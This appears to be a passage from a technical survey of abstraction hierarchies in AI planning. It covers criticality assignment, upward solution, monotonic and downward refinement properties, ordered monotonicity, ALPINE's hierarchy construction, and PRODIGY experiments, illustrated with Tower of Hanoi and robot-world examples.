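RESISTOR had its clearest advantage in manufacturing, where the task was to shape, drill and paint an object from a stock of 100 to 200. Only steel objects could be painted, and the stock held only one. ALPINE left painting until last, so the planner could choose an object and plan the other work before finding that the object could not be painted. HIGHPOINT avoided this by merging painting, drilling and shaping into one level, which left little abstraction. RESISTOR put painting above the other two because painting has an extra precondition, and the planner ran faster than it did with ALPINE or HIGHPOINT.

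Bundy and colleagues conclude that RESISTOR builds better hierarchies than both competitors. The evidence is strong in manufacturing, but elsewhere RESISTOR and HIGHPOINT perform almost equally well. RESISTOR's more consistent advantage over HIGHPOINT is that it builds a hierarchy about 20 to 130 times faster. In *Calculating Criticalities*, Bundy, Giunchiglia and colleagues aim to limit backtracking within a level as well as between levels.

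RESISTOR still relies on the independence assumption. Its formulas use what operators require and achieve, but leave out what they delete. In the example of the one-handed robot, the formulas would treat holding the door and holding the box as two achievable conditions and add their difficulties, even though achieving one always undoes the other.

### Difficulty and importance

*Decision-Theoretic Planning* (2011) describes a variable's criticality as roughly how important it is to solving the planning problem. This importance for the search can differ sharply from what matters to a person who reads the plan.

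In the printing domain, Loaded has the lowest criticality because loading a file is easy. If the file contains salaries and some of the computers are in a public room, the reviewer may care about this condition most. Yet every plan above the lowest level leaves out the step that loads the file. The fixed conditions have the highest criticality, although no plan can change them and the reviewer has nothing to approve about them.

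Reviewers can influence ABSTRIPS only slightly through the ranking a person supplies. If someone worried about open doors ranks Open above other conditions, ABSTRIPS will still class it as a detail as long as the robot can open a door in two steps, and the ranking will affect only its position among the other details. In the three-room example, a person who approves the level 3 plan approves a route through doors A and B without seeing any step that opens them.

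Only preconditions receive a criticality, so some consequences have none. The six-step plan leaves both doors open behind the robot. Neither the goal nor any operator in the example requires a closed door, so the planner would not consider whether to shut them at any level.

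## Upward solution and downward refinement

ABSTRIPS and RESISTOR both choose criticalities by a rule of thumb, and a poor choice can produce abstract plans that the planner cannot refine into concrete ones. Whatever the criticalities, a problem that has a concrete plan also has an abstract one. But a person who approves an abstract plan needs to know that it can be refined into a concrete plan, and only some hierarchies guarantee this.

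### From a concrete plan to an abstract one

A hierarchy has the upward solution property if every concrete solution is the last in a chain of solutions, one per level, each refining the one above it. Bacchus and Yang credit Tenenberg with showing that every ABSTRIPS-style hierarchy has this property.

Yang, Tenenberg and Woods, in *Abstraction in Nonlinear Planning*, give a proof in two steps. The first step deletes one precondition from one operator in a correct concrete plan. The operators' effects don't change, so the same facts are true at every point in the plan, the remaining preconditions still hold, and the plan is still correct. Repeating this until all the low-level preconditions are gone gives a plan of the original length that is correct at the abstract level. The second step removes the operators that served only to satisfy the deleted preconditions, either directly or through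 other operators.

Their example is a robot that carries a box into the next room. It picks up the box, goes to the door, puts the box down, opens the door, picks the box up again and goes through. If the abstract level ignores whether the door is open, the robot doesn't need to open it. It then has no reason to free its hand, so the plan also omits putting the box down and picking it up again. The abstract plan has three steps: pick up the box, go to the door, go through.

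The same argument applies to reduced models, because once a fact no longer appears in any precondition or in the goal, it does not matter which operators add or delete it.

Planners use the contrapositive of this property. Yang and Tenenberg point out in *ABTWEAK* that if a problem has no solution at one level, it has none at any lower level. Suppose that in the two-disk puzzle no operator can put the big disk on peg 3. A planner that ignores the small disk examines only two states, with the big disk on peg 1 or peg 2, before concluding that the puzzle has no solution. A direct search would visit six states to reach the same conclusion.

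The planner can draw this conclusion only after it has searched the whole abstract level. That is easy with two states, but some planners search through possible plans instead of states. The number of possible plans is unlimited, so such a planner may never stop on an impossible problem.

### When the upward link breaks

The proof assumes that the planner accepts any plan that is correct at the abstract level. If the planner also restricts which operators it may use for which purpose, it may reject the plan that the proof supplies.

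Yang and colleagues found this problem with a common shortcut called primary effects. Pushing a box into another room moves both the box and the robot. To save time, the designer declares the box's new position to be the primary effect, so the planner uses pushing only to move boxes. Without this shortcut, their planner failed on many trivial problems.

Suppose the robot must push a box from room 1 to room 2 and on to room 3, and the abstract level includes the robot's position but not the box's. The second push requires both the robot and the box to be in room 2, but the planner ignores the box condition at this level. The only reason left for the first push is to bring the robot into room 2, and the planner may not use pushing for that purpose. It therefore rejects the abstract version of a valid concrete plan. Yang and colleagues report that, in a hierarchy like this, the abstract level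 may have no solution that the planner can refine, so the search there never ends.

They also found that the upward solution property holds again if every operator's primary effects have criticalities at least as high as its other effects. In the robot domain, this means deciding where the boxes go before deciding where the robot goes.

### Justified plans and monotonic refinement

The upward solution property depends on what counts as a refinement. If any correct plan at the lower level counted, a planner could discard the abstract plan and start from scratch, and the result would still be a refinement of it. Bacchus and Yang raise this problem and adapt a stricter definition from *Characterizing abstraction hierarchies for planning* (Knoblock, Tenenberg and Yang, 1991).

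The definition relies on justified plans, in which every operator contributes to the goal or to a later operator that is itself needed. Bacchus and Yang use a slightly stronger version and call a plan well-justified if removing any single operator would make it incorrect. If the goal is to have a door open, the plan "open the door, go into the next room" is not well-justified, because the robot can skip the second step.

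A well-justified plan can still contain unnecessary steps. An example is "open the door, close it, open it again". Removing the first step leaves no open door to close, removing the second leaves no closed door to open, and removing the third leaves the door closed. The plan can be shortened only by removing two steps together. Bacchus and Yang cite a proof by Fink and Yang that finding such redundant groups is NP-complete, so no efficient general method is known.

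A concrete plan is a monotonic refinement of an abstract plan if it gives back exactly that abstract plan when someone drops the added detail and removes the operators that are no longer needed. In symbols, Π′ is a monotonic refinement of Π if

Jus(Abs(Π′)) = Π

where Abs drops the detail and Jus removes the unneeded operators. Both plans must be correct and well-justified at their own levels.

With the big disk on the abstract level, three familiar solutions of the puzzle reduce to these plans:

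| Concrete solution | What remains without the small disk |
|---|---|
| Three moves: MoveSmall 1 to 2, MoveBig 1 to 3, MoveSmall 2 to 3 | MoveBig 1 to 3 |
| Four moves, with the small disk going via peg 3 first | MoveBig 1 to 3 |
| Five moves, with the big disk going via peg 2 | MoveBig 1 to 2, MoveBig 2 to 3 |

The first two solutions are monotonic refinements of MoveBig 1 to 3 and the last is not.

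A hierarchy has the monotonic property if every solvable problem has a chain of plans in which each is a monotonic refinement of the one above. This is stronger than the upward solution property, but it follows from the same proof. Dropping the detail from any concrete solution and removing the unneeded operators gives an abstract plan, and the concrete solution is by definition a monotonic refinement of that plan.

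Every ABSTRIPS-style hierarchy therefore has the monotonic property, whatever its criticalities. A planner can ignore all non-monotonic refinements and still be able to solve any solvable problem. But the property doesn't help in choosing between these hierarchies, since even the worst ones have it.

### AbTweak and partially ordered plans

The plans so far have been fixed sequences, but many planners leave the order of two steps open until they have a reason to settle it. Yang and colleagues give the example of drilling a hole in a block of wood and nailing a plate to it. If the hole and the nails are far apart, either job can come first. If a nail would stick out into the space for the hole, the drilling must come first. A planner that had put the nailing first would have to revise its plan, while one that had left the order open would only need to add an ordering constraint.

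AbTweak combines ABSTRIPS-style abstraction with Chapman's planner TWEAK. A TWEAK plan consists of operators and constraints on their order and on the objects they apply to. The plan is correct if every complete sequence that satisfies these constraints is correct.

The number of sequences can grow exponentially with the number of operators, so checking each one would take too long. Chapman found a test that takes only polynomial time. For each precondition of a step, the test checks for an earlier operator that makes it true, called its establisher. It also checks for "clobberers", operators that might come before the step and make the precondition false. Each clobberer must be followed by a "white knight", an operator that makes the precondition true again before the step.

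Removing unneeded operators from a partially ordered plan takes more care. Suppose a step has an establisher, a possible clobberer and a white knight. A simple clean-up that keeps only establishers would delete the white knight, and the plan would then fail in every sequence where the clobberer undoes the step's precondition. AbTweak's definition of a justified plan therefore keeps white knights and any ordering constraint that prevents a clobbering. Yang and colleagues proved that, with these additions, AbTweak has the monotonic property under every assignment of criticalities.

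They illustrate the result with a puzzle that has three disks, all on peg 1, where the only goal is to have the large disk on peg 3. This concrete plan solves it:

1. MoveSmall 1 to 3.
2. MoveMedium 1 to 2.
3. MoveSmall 3 to 2.
4. MoveLarge 1 to 3.

Dropping the small disk leaves MoveMedium 1 to 2 and MoveLarge 1 to 3. Dropping the medium disk as well leaves only MoveLarge 1 to 3. Each plan in this chain is a monotonic refinement of the shorter one above it.

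AbTweak uses the property to cut down its search. Once an abstract plan has established a precondition, the planner protects it, and it abandons any refinement in which new operators are bound to undo or replace everything that established the condition. Yang, Tenenberg and Woods (1995), in *On the Implementation and Evaluation of AbTweak*, measured the effect on the full three-disk puzzle. The conditions concern the three disks and which objects are pegs. Ranking these four kinds of condition in every possible order gives 24 hierarchies. For three of them, AbTweak expanded the following numbers of states:

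| Conditions, most critical first | With protection | Without protection |
|---|---|---|
| Pegs, large, medium, small | 57 | 57 |
| Pegs, medium, large, small | 86 | 1,009 |
| Medium, pegs, large, small | 94 | 1,008 |

Protection reduced the search more than tenfold in the last two hierarchies. The totals without protection are so close to 1,000 that a search limit may have cut them off, which would make the true saving larger. In the first hierarchy, refinement never disturbs the abstract plan, so protection had nothing to prevent and increased the planner's time from 30.5 to 38.2 seconds.

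Protection can also slow the search, as Yang and colleagues found in their earlier experiments with hierarchies that ranked the small disk above the medium disk and the medium disk above the large one. With these hierarchies, the planner protected the conditions that are easiest to restore, which ruled out many short solutions.

The monotonic property guarantees only that some abstract plan leads to a solution, and the planner may find a different abstract plan first. If it keeps refining that plan forever, it will never reach the solution. AbTweak therefore divides its effort between refining the plans it has and looking for alternatives. Its Left-Wedge strategy gives most of the effort to the more detailed plans. In the first hierarchy, Left-Wedge needed 57 expansions, compared with 471 for a breadth-first search that treated all levels alike.

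### The downward refinement property

The downward refinement property (DRP) would make those alternatives unnecessary. Bacchus and Yang's formal definition requires every well-justified abstract solution to have a monotonic refinement at the next level down. Since this applies at each level, the planner can continue level by level until it has a concrete plan.

In their introduction, they say the property applies "given that a concrete solution exists", and they also assume a concrete solution in their theorem on sufficient conditions, but they omit this condition from the formal definition.

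If MoveSmall is removed from the puzzle, the problem becomes unsolvable, but MoveBig 1 to 3 is still correct at the abstract level. This plan shows that the hierarchy lacks the DRP under the formal definition. The wording with the proviso excludes this problem, so the hierarchy may still have the DRP under that wording.

The two versions are equivalent when the problem is known to be solvable. But a person who approves an abstract plan often doesn't know whether the problem is solvable. In that case, the version with the proviso doesn't assure them that the plan can be carried out. It guarantees only that if the plan fails, every other plan would have failed too. The theorem supports this weaker version, so it is the one meant here unless stated otherwise.

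### Both hierarchies for the two-disk puzzle

The two-disk puzzle has two natural hierarchies, one with the big disk at the abstract level and one with the small disk there. Only the first has the downward refinement property (DRP).

With the big disk at the top of the hierarchy, every abstract solution is a series of moves such as MoveBig 1 to 2 followed by MoveBig 2 to 3. Each move requires the small disk to be on the remaining peg, which it can reach from any other peg in one move without affecting the big disk. After the last abstract step, the small disk needs at most one more move to reach its goal peg. Every gap can therefore be filled with at most one operator, whatever the starting position and the goal.

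When the small disk is at the top level of the hierarchy, the goal there is SmallOn(3), and the shortest abstract solution is to move the small disk from peg 1 to peg 3. Because the concrete problem is solvable, the downward refinement property (DRP) requires this plan to have a monotonic refinement.

The refinement can't include any other move of the small disk. Each of the small disk's moves starts where the previous one ended, so removing a move would leave the next one without its precondition or, if it was the last, leave the goal unmet. All of the moves would therefore remain in the plan after the facts about the big disk were removed, and the result would no longer be the single step MoveSmall 1 to 3.

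The planner can thus insert only moves of the big disk, either before or after the abstract step. There are six such moves:

| Inserted operator | Before MoveSmall 1 to 3 (both disks on peg 1) | After MoveSmall 1 to 3 (small disk on peg 3, big disk on peg 1) |
|---|---|---|
| MoveBig 1 to 2 | Fails: needs the small disk on peg 3 | Works |
| MoveBig 1 to 3 | Fails: needs the small disk on peg 2 | Fails: needs the small disk on peg 2 |
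| MoveBig 2 to 1 or 2 to 3 | Fails: the big disk is not on peg 2 | Fails: the big disk is not on peg 2 |
| MoveBig 3 to 1 or 3 to 2 | Fails: the big disk is not on peg 3 | Fails: the big disk is not on peg 3 |

The only possible insertion moves the big disk to peg 2. MoveBig 2 to 3 then needs the small disk on peg 1, but the small disk is on peg 3, so the big disk can only go back to peg 1. However many moves the planner inserts, the big disk never reaches peg 3. MoveSmall 1 to 3 has no monotonic refinement, so this hierarchy lacks the DRP.

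The monotonic property still holds because the three-move solution is a monotonic refinement of a longer abstract plan, MoveSmall 1 to 2 followed by MoveSmall 2 to 3. A planner that starts with the shortest abstract plan has to abandon it and find the longer one.

The result also depends on the strict definition of refinement. The four-move solution begins with the abstract plan's step, MoveSmall 1 to 3, so it would qualify if a refinement only had to include the abstract operators in the right order. It fails the stricter test because the small disk then leaves peg 3 and has to return, which undoes what the abstract plan had achieved and achieves it again.

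### Sufficient conditions

Trying every insertion works for two disks but not for a realistic problem, so Bacchus and Yang looked for conditions that guarantee the DRP and that a program can check in advance. They start from a general condition on the gaps between neighbouring abstract steps. In each gap, the abstract plan fixes certain facts and leaves the rest open. The hierarchy has the DRP if the planner can get from any state that the first step may leave behind to one where the second step applies, without changing any of the fixed facts on the way.

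The simplest way to meet this condition is complete independence, where no operator involves facts from both levels. The low-level part of the problem is then a separate problem, and the planner can add its solution to the end of the abstract plan. That separate problem might be unsolvable, so the guarantee holds only if a concrete solution exists. A program can check for independence in polynomial time by reading the operators. The puzzle doesn't qualify, because MoveBig has a precondition about the small disk.

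Complete low-level connectivity, which allows operators to mix the levels, requires that the planner can get from any arrangement of the low-level facts to any other without changing the high-level facts. The puzzle meets this condition when the big disk is at the high level, because the small disk can move to any peg at any time. It doesn't when the small disk is at the high level, because the big disk can move only between the two pegs that the small disk leaves free. Checking for connectivity is much harder in general. Twenty true-or-false facts allow over a million arrangements, and deciding whether one can lead to another is itself a planning problem with no limit on the length of the plan.

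Necessary connectivity is less demanding because it considers only the gaps that could occur in a plan. Bacchus and Yang also limit the length of the sequence that may fill a gap to a fixed number k. The test takes each pair of operators α and β that change facts at the abstract level:

1. If β could never come directly after α, because their conditions at the abstract level contradict each other, the pair passes.
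2. If β has no preconditions for the planner to restore at the lower level, the pair passes.
3. Otherwise, the program starts from the facts that must hold after α and looks for a sequence of up to k operators that achieves everything β requires. The sequence may not change any fact at the abstract level. If the program finds one, the pair passes.

If every pair passes at every level, the hierarchy has the DRP. In the puzzle with the big disk at the top level of the hierarchy, there are 36 ordered pairs of big-disk moves, and 12 of them can occur in succession. In six of these, the big disk goes straight back and the small disk is already in the right place. In the other six, the small disk must move once between the two big-disk moves. All 12 pairs pass with k = 1.

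With the small disk at the top of the hierarchy, every pair of small-disk moves passes the check too, since MoveSmall has no precondition about the big disk. The gap that can't be filled is between the last move and the goal, so the check will miss this failure unless it includes the dummy operator that represents the goal.

For a fixed k, the test takes polynomial time. With N operators, there are about N² pairs and at most about N^k sequences to try for each. With 1,000 operators and k = 3, that can still mean up to about 1,000^5, or 10^15, sequences. The test can also reject a hierarchy that has the DRP, for example because one gap needs k + 1 operators.

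Bacchus and Yang point out that necessary connectivity, unlike the short-plan test in ABSTRIPS, requires all the preconditions of β to hold at once. It would therefore detect the conflict that stops the one-handed robot at the spring door.

### Why few domains qualify

Bacchus and Yang describe the DRP as a strong requirement that is "not often met in practice". In *Planning with Abstraction Hierarchies can be Exponentially Less Efficient*, Bäckström and Jonsson (1995) list it among the ideal conditions for fast hierarchical planning. They consider these conditions unlikely to hold in many real applications, if any.

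One reason is that some actions can't be undone. Yang and colleagues built a version of the Tower of Hanoi with a small disk and two medium ones. A medium disk may not move to a peg that holds the other medium disk, but the two can move together if they start on the same peg. Once they are on separate pegs, no operator can reunite them. If both must go from peg 1 to peg 3, moving one of them alone makes the goal unreachable. The planner can't detect this at an abstract level that ignores the other medium disk, and it tries moving one disk first because that has a lower cost than moving both.

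None of the three natural hierarchies for this domain has the DRP. The one with the small disk at the top level fails as it did in the two-disk puzzle, because if the small disk goes straight to peg 3, it blocks that peg. Protecting the abstract plan still reduced the number of states expanded, from 69 to 27 in one hierarchy, from 1,001 to 70 in another and from 1,001 to 84 in the third.

Scarce resources cause similar failures. In the manufacturing domain of the previous section, only one object in the stock could be painted, so an abstract plan that chose any other object had no refinement. One such plan is enough to violate the DRP, and in a large domain one can arise in many ways.

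The downward refinement property occurs in some well-known test domains. Bacchus and Yang found that the hierarchies Knoblock had used for the Tower of Hanoi, an extended STRIPS domain and a machine shop all passed their test for it. They believe the property contributed significantly to the large savings he reported. His results may therefore be weak evidence about domains without it.

For other domains, Bacchus and Yang settle for a "near-DRP" hierarchy. The probability that an abstract plan has a refinement must reach a chosen threshold at every level, and it must not fall as the planner moves down. This can make the search efficient on average, but a particular plan that a person has approved may still be impossible to carry out.

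### Actions with uncertain outcomes

All these definitions assume that an operator always has the same effects. But a robot's gripper may slip, so the robot needs a policy that determines what to do in each state it may reach, rather than a fixed sequence of actions. *Learning Bilevel Policies over Symbolic World Models for Long-Horizon Planning* (Chen, Hofmann and colleagues, 2026) extends the DRP to this case.

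The framework uses two versions of a problem, a high-level one with symbolic facts and a low-level one with details such as the exact positions of objects. A labelling function L translates each low-level state into a high-level one. A policy solves a problem if it reaches the goal with probability 1. The set exec(s, π) contains every state that could directly follow s under policy π.

The nondeterministic downward refinement property holds if, for every high-level policy π_high that solves the high-level problem, there is a low-level policy π_low that solves the low-level problem and meets this condition:

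L(s′) ∈ exec(L(s), π_high) ∪ {L(s)}

The condition applies to every state s that the low-level policy can reach and every possible successor s′. Each low-level step must therefore either leave the high-level state unchanged or move to one that the high-level policy allows next. Never changing the high-level state would meet the condition, but the low-level policy must also reach the goal.

Suppose the high-level policy is to move the big disk from peg 1 to peg 3. If the gripper sometimes drops the disk back onto peg 1, the high-level state hasn't changed and the robot can try again. If the disk sometimes lands on peg 2 but the high-level model lists only peg 3 as an outcome, the condition fails for any low-level policy that risks this. The designer can add peg 2 as a possible outcome. The high-level policy must then include a move from peg 2, and a reviewer would see that the disk may end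 up there.

Like Bacchus and Yang's formal definition, this definition has no proviso that the low-level problem is solvable. It also covers every outcome that the low-level policy can produce. But it requires only that a suitable low-level policy exists. In Chen and colleagues' system, BISON, a neural network learns the low-level policy from demonstrations, and training may not produce a suitable one.

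### Length, cost and side effects

Even where the DRP holds, the refined plan may be much longer than necessary. Bäckström and Jonsson constructed problems where a hierarchy with the DRP leads the planner to a solution exponentially longer than the shortest one.

Nor does the cheapest abstract plan always have the cheapest refinement. Yang and colleagues added an operator to the three-disk puzzle that moves the medium and large disks together, at a cost of 2. With the large disk on the top level, the planner can choose between two abstract plans. Moving the large disk alone is cheaper, but its refinement is the usual seven-step solution. Moving the two disks together leads to a plan with only three steps:

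1. MoveSmall 1 to 2.
2. MoveMediumAndLarge 1 to 3.
3. MoveSmall 2 to 3.

This plan has a total cost of 4. A planner that relied on the DRP and committed to the lowest-cost abstract plan would never find it. Left-Wedge found it after 13 expansions because it reserves some effort for the alternatives. A depth-first search across the levels took 142 expansions.

The DRP also doesn't limit side effects at the lower level. For example, when the big disk is at the top level of the hierarchy, the four-move solution of the two-disk puzzle passes even the strict test for a monotonic refinement, although it includes a detour over peg 3.

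## Ordered monotonicity and automatically generated hierarchies

Even if a hierarchy has the DRP, a planner may add moves of the big disk while it fills in the moves of the small one. Ordered monotonicity rules this out. A program can also build hierarchies with this property from the operator descriptions alone.

### Establishment and ordered refinement

The formal definitions come from Knoblock and colleagues. An operator α establishes a condition p for a later operator β if p is a precondition of β and α is the last operator before β that has p as an effect. In the four-move solution of the puzzle, MoveSmall 1 to 3 establishes SmallOn(3) for MoveSmall 3 to 2, which establishes SmallOn(2) for MoveBig 1 to 3.

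Knoblock's definition of refinement allows the planner to insert both moves because this chain ends in SmallOn(2), a condition omitted at the abstract level. A refinement is ordered if the only operators that add or delete abstract-level facts are the counterparts of operators in the abstract plan. A hierarchy is ordered monotonic if, for every problem, every refinement of every justified abstract solution is ordered.

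The puzzle fails this test when the small disk is at the abstract level. Suppose both disks start on peg 1 and the only goal is BigOn(3). The goal contains no abstract condition, so the abstract plan is empty. To reach the goal, the planner inserts MoveSmall 1 to 2 and MoveBig 1 to 3. Both operators serve a condition omitted from the abstract level, but the first also moves the small disk, which the abstract plan did not move.

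In the Tower of Hanoi, ordered monotonicity holds when the big disk is at the abstract level, but the property doesn't cover a planner that inserts unnecessary moves.

### Each property without the other

Adding one operator to the puzzle gives a hierarchy that has the DRP but is not ordered monotonic. The operator, MovePair x to y, requires both disks to be on peg x and moves them together to peg y. The big disk is at the abstract level. The small disk can still move to any peg on its own, so the planner can fill every gap without moving the big disk, and the hierarchy therefore has the DRP.

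Now suppose both disks start on peg 1 and the only goal is SmallOn(3). The abstract plan is again empty, which means the big disk stays where it is. The planner can refine this plan with MoveSmall 1 to 3, which leaves the big disk alone. But it can also use MovePair 1 to 3, which achieves the same goal in one step and moves the big disk too. A reviewer who had approved leaving the big disk alone could get either result.

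The reverse case is the puzzle in which the small disk can't reach peg 2. The same thing happens in a robot world with locks and keys that Knoblock used for testing. Its abstract level records only which room each box is in, so an abstract plan may send a box through a locked door whose key the robot can't reach. That plan has no refinement, but no refinement of any other abstract plan takes a box into a room that wasn't already in the plan being refined.

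Knoblock calls the two properties orthogonal. For a solvable problem, ordered monotonicity ensures that some abstract solution can be refined without changing the abstract facts.

### A restriction on the operators

The definition of ordered monotonicity covers every refinement of every abstract plan, and no program could list them all. Knoblock therefore looked for a restriction that a program can check operator by operator. Let Level(f) be the level of fact f, with 0 as the most detailed. For every operator, any two effects e and e′ and any precondition p must satisfy:

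Level(e) = Level(e′)

Level(e) ≥ Level(p)

All the effects of an operator must therefore share one level, and its preconditions may not be on a higher level than its effects.

To see why this is enough, suppose the planner inserts an operator to achieve a condition at level 0. One of the operator's effects is at level 0, so all of them are. Its preconditions can't be any higher, so they are at level 0 too. The same reasoning applies to any operator inserted to achieve those preconditions, and so on back through the chain, so no inserted operator can change a fact above level 0. Knoblock uses the same argument to prove this for every level, by induction on the length of the chain.

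The operators of the original puzzle satisfy the restriction when the big disk is assigned to level 1. MoveSmall mentions only the small disk, and MoveBig has effects at level 1 and preconditions at levels 0 and 1. MovePair violates the restriction because it changes the positions of both disks.

The restriction is sufficient for ordered monotonicity but not necessary, so it rules out some hierarchies that have the property. Knoblock also gives a less demanding version for a single problem. It applies only to operators that could help reach the goal, either directly or by achieving a precondition of another such operator. The effects for which the planner might use an operator must be at least as high in the hierarchy as its other effects and its preconditions. In the robot world, the hierarchy can then treat doors as a detail when the task is to move boxes, but not when the goal requires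 a particular door to be closed.

### Building the hierarchy for the two-disk puzzle

Knoblock (1990), in *Learning Abstraction Hierarchies for Problem Solving*, introduced ALPINE, a program that turns these restrictions into hierarchies. Its basic algorithm builds a graph in which each fact shares a node with its negation, because no operator can change one without changing the other. An arrow from one fact to another means that the first cannot be on a lower level than the second.

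**Collecting the constraints.** The puzzle has six facts and twelve operators, six for each disk. MoveSmall 1 to 2 adds SmallOn(2) and deletes SmallOn(1). These effects must share a level, so the algorithm draws arrows between them in both directions. The other small-disk moves link the remaining SmallOn pairs in the same way, and the big-disk moves link the three BigOn facts.

The algorithm then picks one effect of each operator and draws an arrow from it to each precondition. For MoveSmall this adds nothing new. MoveBig also requires the small disk to be on the third peg, which adds these arrows if the algorithm always picks the fact that the operator makes true:

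| Operator | New arrow |
|---|---|
| MoveBig 1 to 2 | BigOn(2) → SmallOn(3) |
| MoveBig 2 to 1 | BigOn(1) → SmallOn(3) |
| MoveBig 1 to 3 | BigOn(3) → SmallOn(2) |
| MoveBig 3 to 1 | BigOn(1) → SmallOn(2) |
| MoveBig 2 to 3 | BigOn(3) → SmallOn(1) |
| MoveBig 3 to 2 | BigOn(2) → SmallOn(1) |

If arrows lead from one fact to another and back, neither may be lower than the other, so both must be on the same level. The three SmallOn facts form one such group and the three BigOn facts form another. No arrow leads from a SmallOn fact to a BigOn fact, so the two groups remain separate.

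**Sorting the groups.** All the remaining arrows lead from the big disk to the small one, so the big disk cannot be on a lower level than the small disk. The only two-level hierarchy therefore has the big disk at the top. The reverse order would violate all six arrows in the table. It would also violate ordered monotonicity itself, as the problem with the single goal BigOn(3) showed.

With n disks, the algorithm produces n levels, ordered by disk size. Its running time is linear in the total length of the operator descriptions. The version for single problems takes longer but still runs in polynomial time. If a problem with three disks involves only the two smaller ones, this version leaves out the largest disk and produces two levels.

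### Removing unnecessary constraints

In richer domains, the basic algorithm often draws so many arrows that most facts end up in one group. Knoblock added two changes that remove arrows while keeping the guarantee.

ALPINE uses primary effects, which restrict what a planner may use each operator for. In the puzzle with MovePair, if the designer declares that MovePair's primary effect is to move the big disk, the planner will never use it just to move the small one. ALPINE can then drop the arrows from the small disk to the big one, and the puzzle has two levels again.

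ALPINE also ignores a precondition if the planner will never have to achieve it by changing something on a higher level. This is true of conditions that no operator can change and conditions that the surrounding plan already requires. For example, the robot must be in the room next to a door both to open the door and to push a box through it. Once the abstract plan has brought the robot there, opening the door never requires a trip to another room, so whether the door is open can be a lower-level detail than which room the robot is in.

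To find more of these cases, ALPINE adds conditions that follow from the goal. If the goal is to have box A next to box B and box A in room 2, then box B must also be in room 2. With this condition added, ALPINE can plan which room each box goes to before it considers which boxes go next to each other.

### Tests in PRODIGY

*A Theory of Abstraction for Hierarchical Planning* (Knoblock, 1990) describes how the algorithm automatically produces the hierarchy for the Tower of Hanoi and how this reduces the search space from exponential to linear. Holte, Zimmer and MacDonald later showed, by analysis and experiment, that planning one disk at a time in this order finds the shortest solution with the least work.

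The other three domains were the STRIPS robot world, a larger robot world with locks and keys, and a machine shop where the planner chooses operations on parts and schedules them. Knoblock generated the problems at random and gave PRODIGY up to 600 seconds for each. ALPINE analysed each domain once in advance and then built a hierarchy for every problem. These are the processor times in seconds:

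| Domain | Problems (solvable) | One-time analysis | Average per hierarchy | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| STRIPS robot world | 200 (197) | 12.3 | 1.2 | 0.3–2.8 |
| Larger robot world | 250 (206) | 33.9 | 1.5 | 0.4–4.5 |
| Machine shop | 250 (186) | 14.9 | 1.4 | 0.4–3.8 |

On a random problem in the larger robot world, which required putting three boxes in place when several of the doors were locked, ALPINE's hierarchy cut planning time from 194.6 to 19.2 seconds, nodes searched from 4,069 to 194, and plan length from 76 to 45 steps. On a machine-shop problem with two parts, it cut planning time from 164.7 to 7.0 seconds and nodes searched from 5,150 to 39, with no change in plan length. These times include building the hierarchy but not the one-time analysis.

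On the full problem set for the larger robot world, PRODIGY with ALPINE solved every solvable problem in under 200 seconds. Without abstraction, PRODIGY left some unsolved after 600 seconds and used more than three times as much time in total. But the overall difference was not significant in a problem-by-problem statistical test. On short problems, building and using the hierarchy took more time than it saved. The advantage over plain PRODIGY became significant on problems with solutions of at least 40 steps in the robot world and at least 10 steps in the machine shop.

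Solutions were significantly shorter with ALPINE in all three domains. In the STRIPS world this was the main benefit, since planning times did not differ significantly from those of plain PRODIGY. On the hardest problems, plain PRODIGY's solutions were on average 50 percent longer because it had saved time by adding steps to undo its mistakes instead of searching for a better plan.

#### Comparison with ABSTRIPS

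In the STRIPS world, too, PRODIGY was significantly faster over the whole set of problems with ALPINE's hierarchies than with the ABSTRIPS hierarchy, and its solutions were significantly shorter. On the problem with five goals that took 83.0 seconds with the ABSTRIPS hierarchy, PRODIGY took 10.2 seconds with ALPINE's, searched 114 nodes and found a plan of the same length.

Closing a door may require the robot to go to another room, so ALPINE put the robot's room and the state of the doors on the same level. If the planner closed a door from the wrong side, it found the conflict immediately, whereas with the ABSTRIPS hierarchy it found the conflict only at the next level.

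#### Comparison with control rules

Knoblock also compared ALPINE with rules that guide PRODIGY's choices during the search. In the larger robot world, PRODIGY's speed did not differ significantly between ALPINE and handwritten rules, even on the longer problems, but its solutions were shorter with ALPINE. In the machine shop, PRODIGY was significantly faster with ALPINE than with the handwritten rules on problems with solutions of at least 10 steps.

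Two learning programs, EBL and STATIC, generated further rules for the machine shop. ALPINE did not differ significantly from either over all the solvable problems, but it was faster than EBL on the longer ones. All sets of rules had an advantage on many unsolvable problems, because a planner with a suitable rule can detect at once that there is no solution, while a planner with a hierarchy must first search at least the whole top level.

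On the larger solvable problems, ALPINE combined with the handwritten rules did better than any single method. The hierarchy divided the problem into levels, and the rules guided the search within each level.

### When the hierarchy collapses

If the arrows connect all the facts in one large cycle, ALPINE has to put them all on one level, and there is no abstraction. This can happen even when the problem has a useful hierarchy. For example, to build a stack with block A on B, B on C and C on the table, a planner can place C first, then B, then A, without disturbing a block it has placed. This order gives an ordered monotonic hierarchy with three levels. ALPINE can't find it because it uses only the general operator descriptions, which allow the position of any block to affect that of any other.

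The result also depends on how the designer writes the operators. Most of Knoblock's examples for the Tower of Hanoi use separate operators for each disk. A more compact description has one operator that moves any disk, with the precondition that no smaller disk is on either peg. The basic version of ALPINE then has only one kind of fact to work with, "disk on peg", and finds no abstraction. Knoblock built an extended version that determines which disks affect each other and produces the usual hierarchy, but its graph needs many more nodes, so building the hierarchy is slower.

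In *Justified Plans and Ordered Hierarchies*, Fink found that ALPINE's hierarchies often have too few levels. He proposed "semi-ordered" hierarchies, which use stricter definitions of a justified plan. A plan that achieves something, undoes it and achieves it again may pass Knoblock's test of justification but fail a stricter one. Excluding such plans leaves fewer refinements that could disturb the abstract level, so more hierarchies qualify. Fink also wrote an algorithm that chooses primary effects automatically. Knoblock replied that it was unclear whether the stricter definitions would produce better hierarchies than ALPINE's.

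### Smith and Peot's critique

Smith and Peot published *A critical look at Knoblock's hierarchy mechanism* in 1992. Knoblock responds to two of their points.

They noted that ALPINE would sometimes find slightly finer hierarchies if it treated a fact and its negation separately. Knoblock agreed and called this a straightforward extension that would leave the basic algorithms unchanged.

Their other, more serious point was that ordered monotonicity prevents operators from interfering with the abstract plan but doesn't stop the planner from choosing the wrong objects for it. In the manufacturing domain, for example, if the planner chose an unpaintable object, nothing would disturb the abstract plan, but the planner would still have to go back and choose another object.

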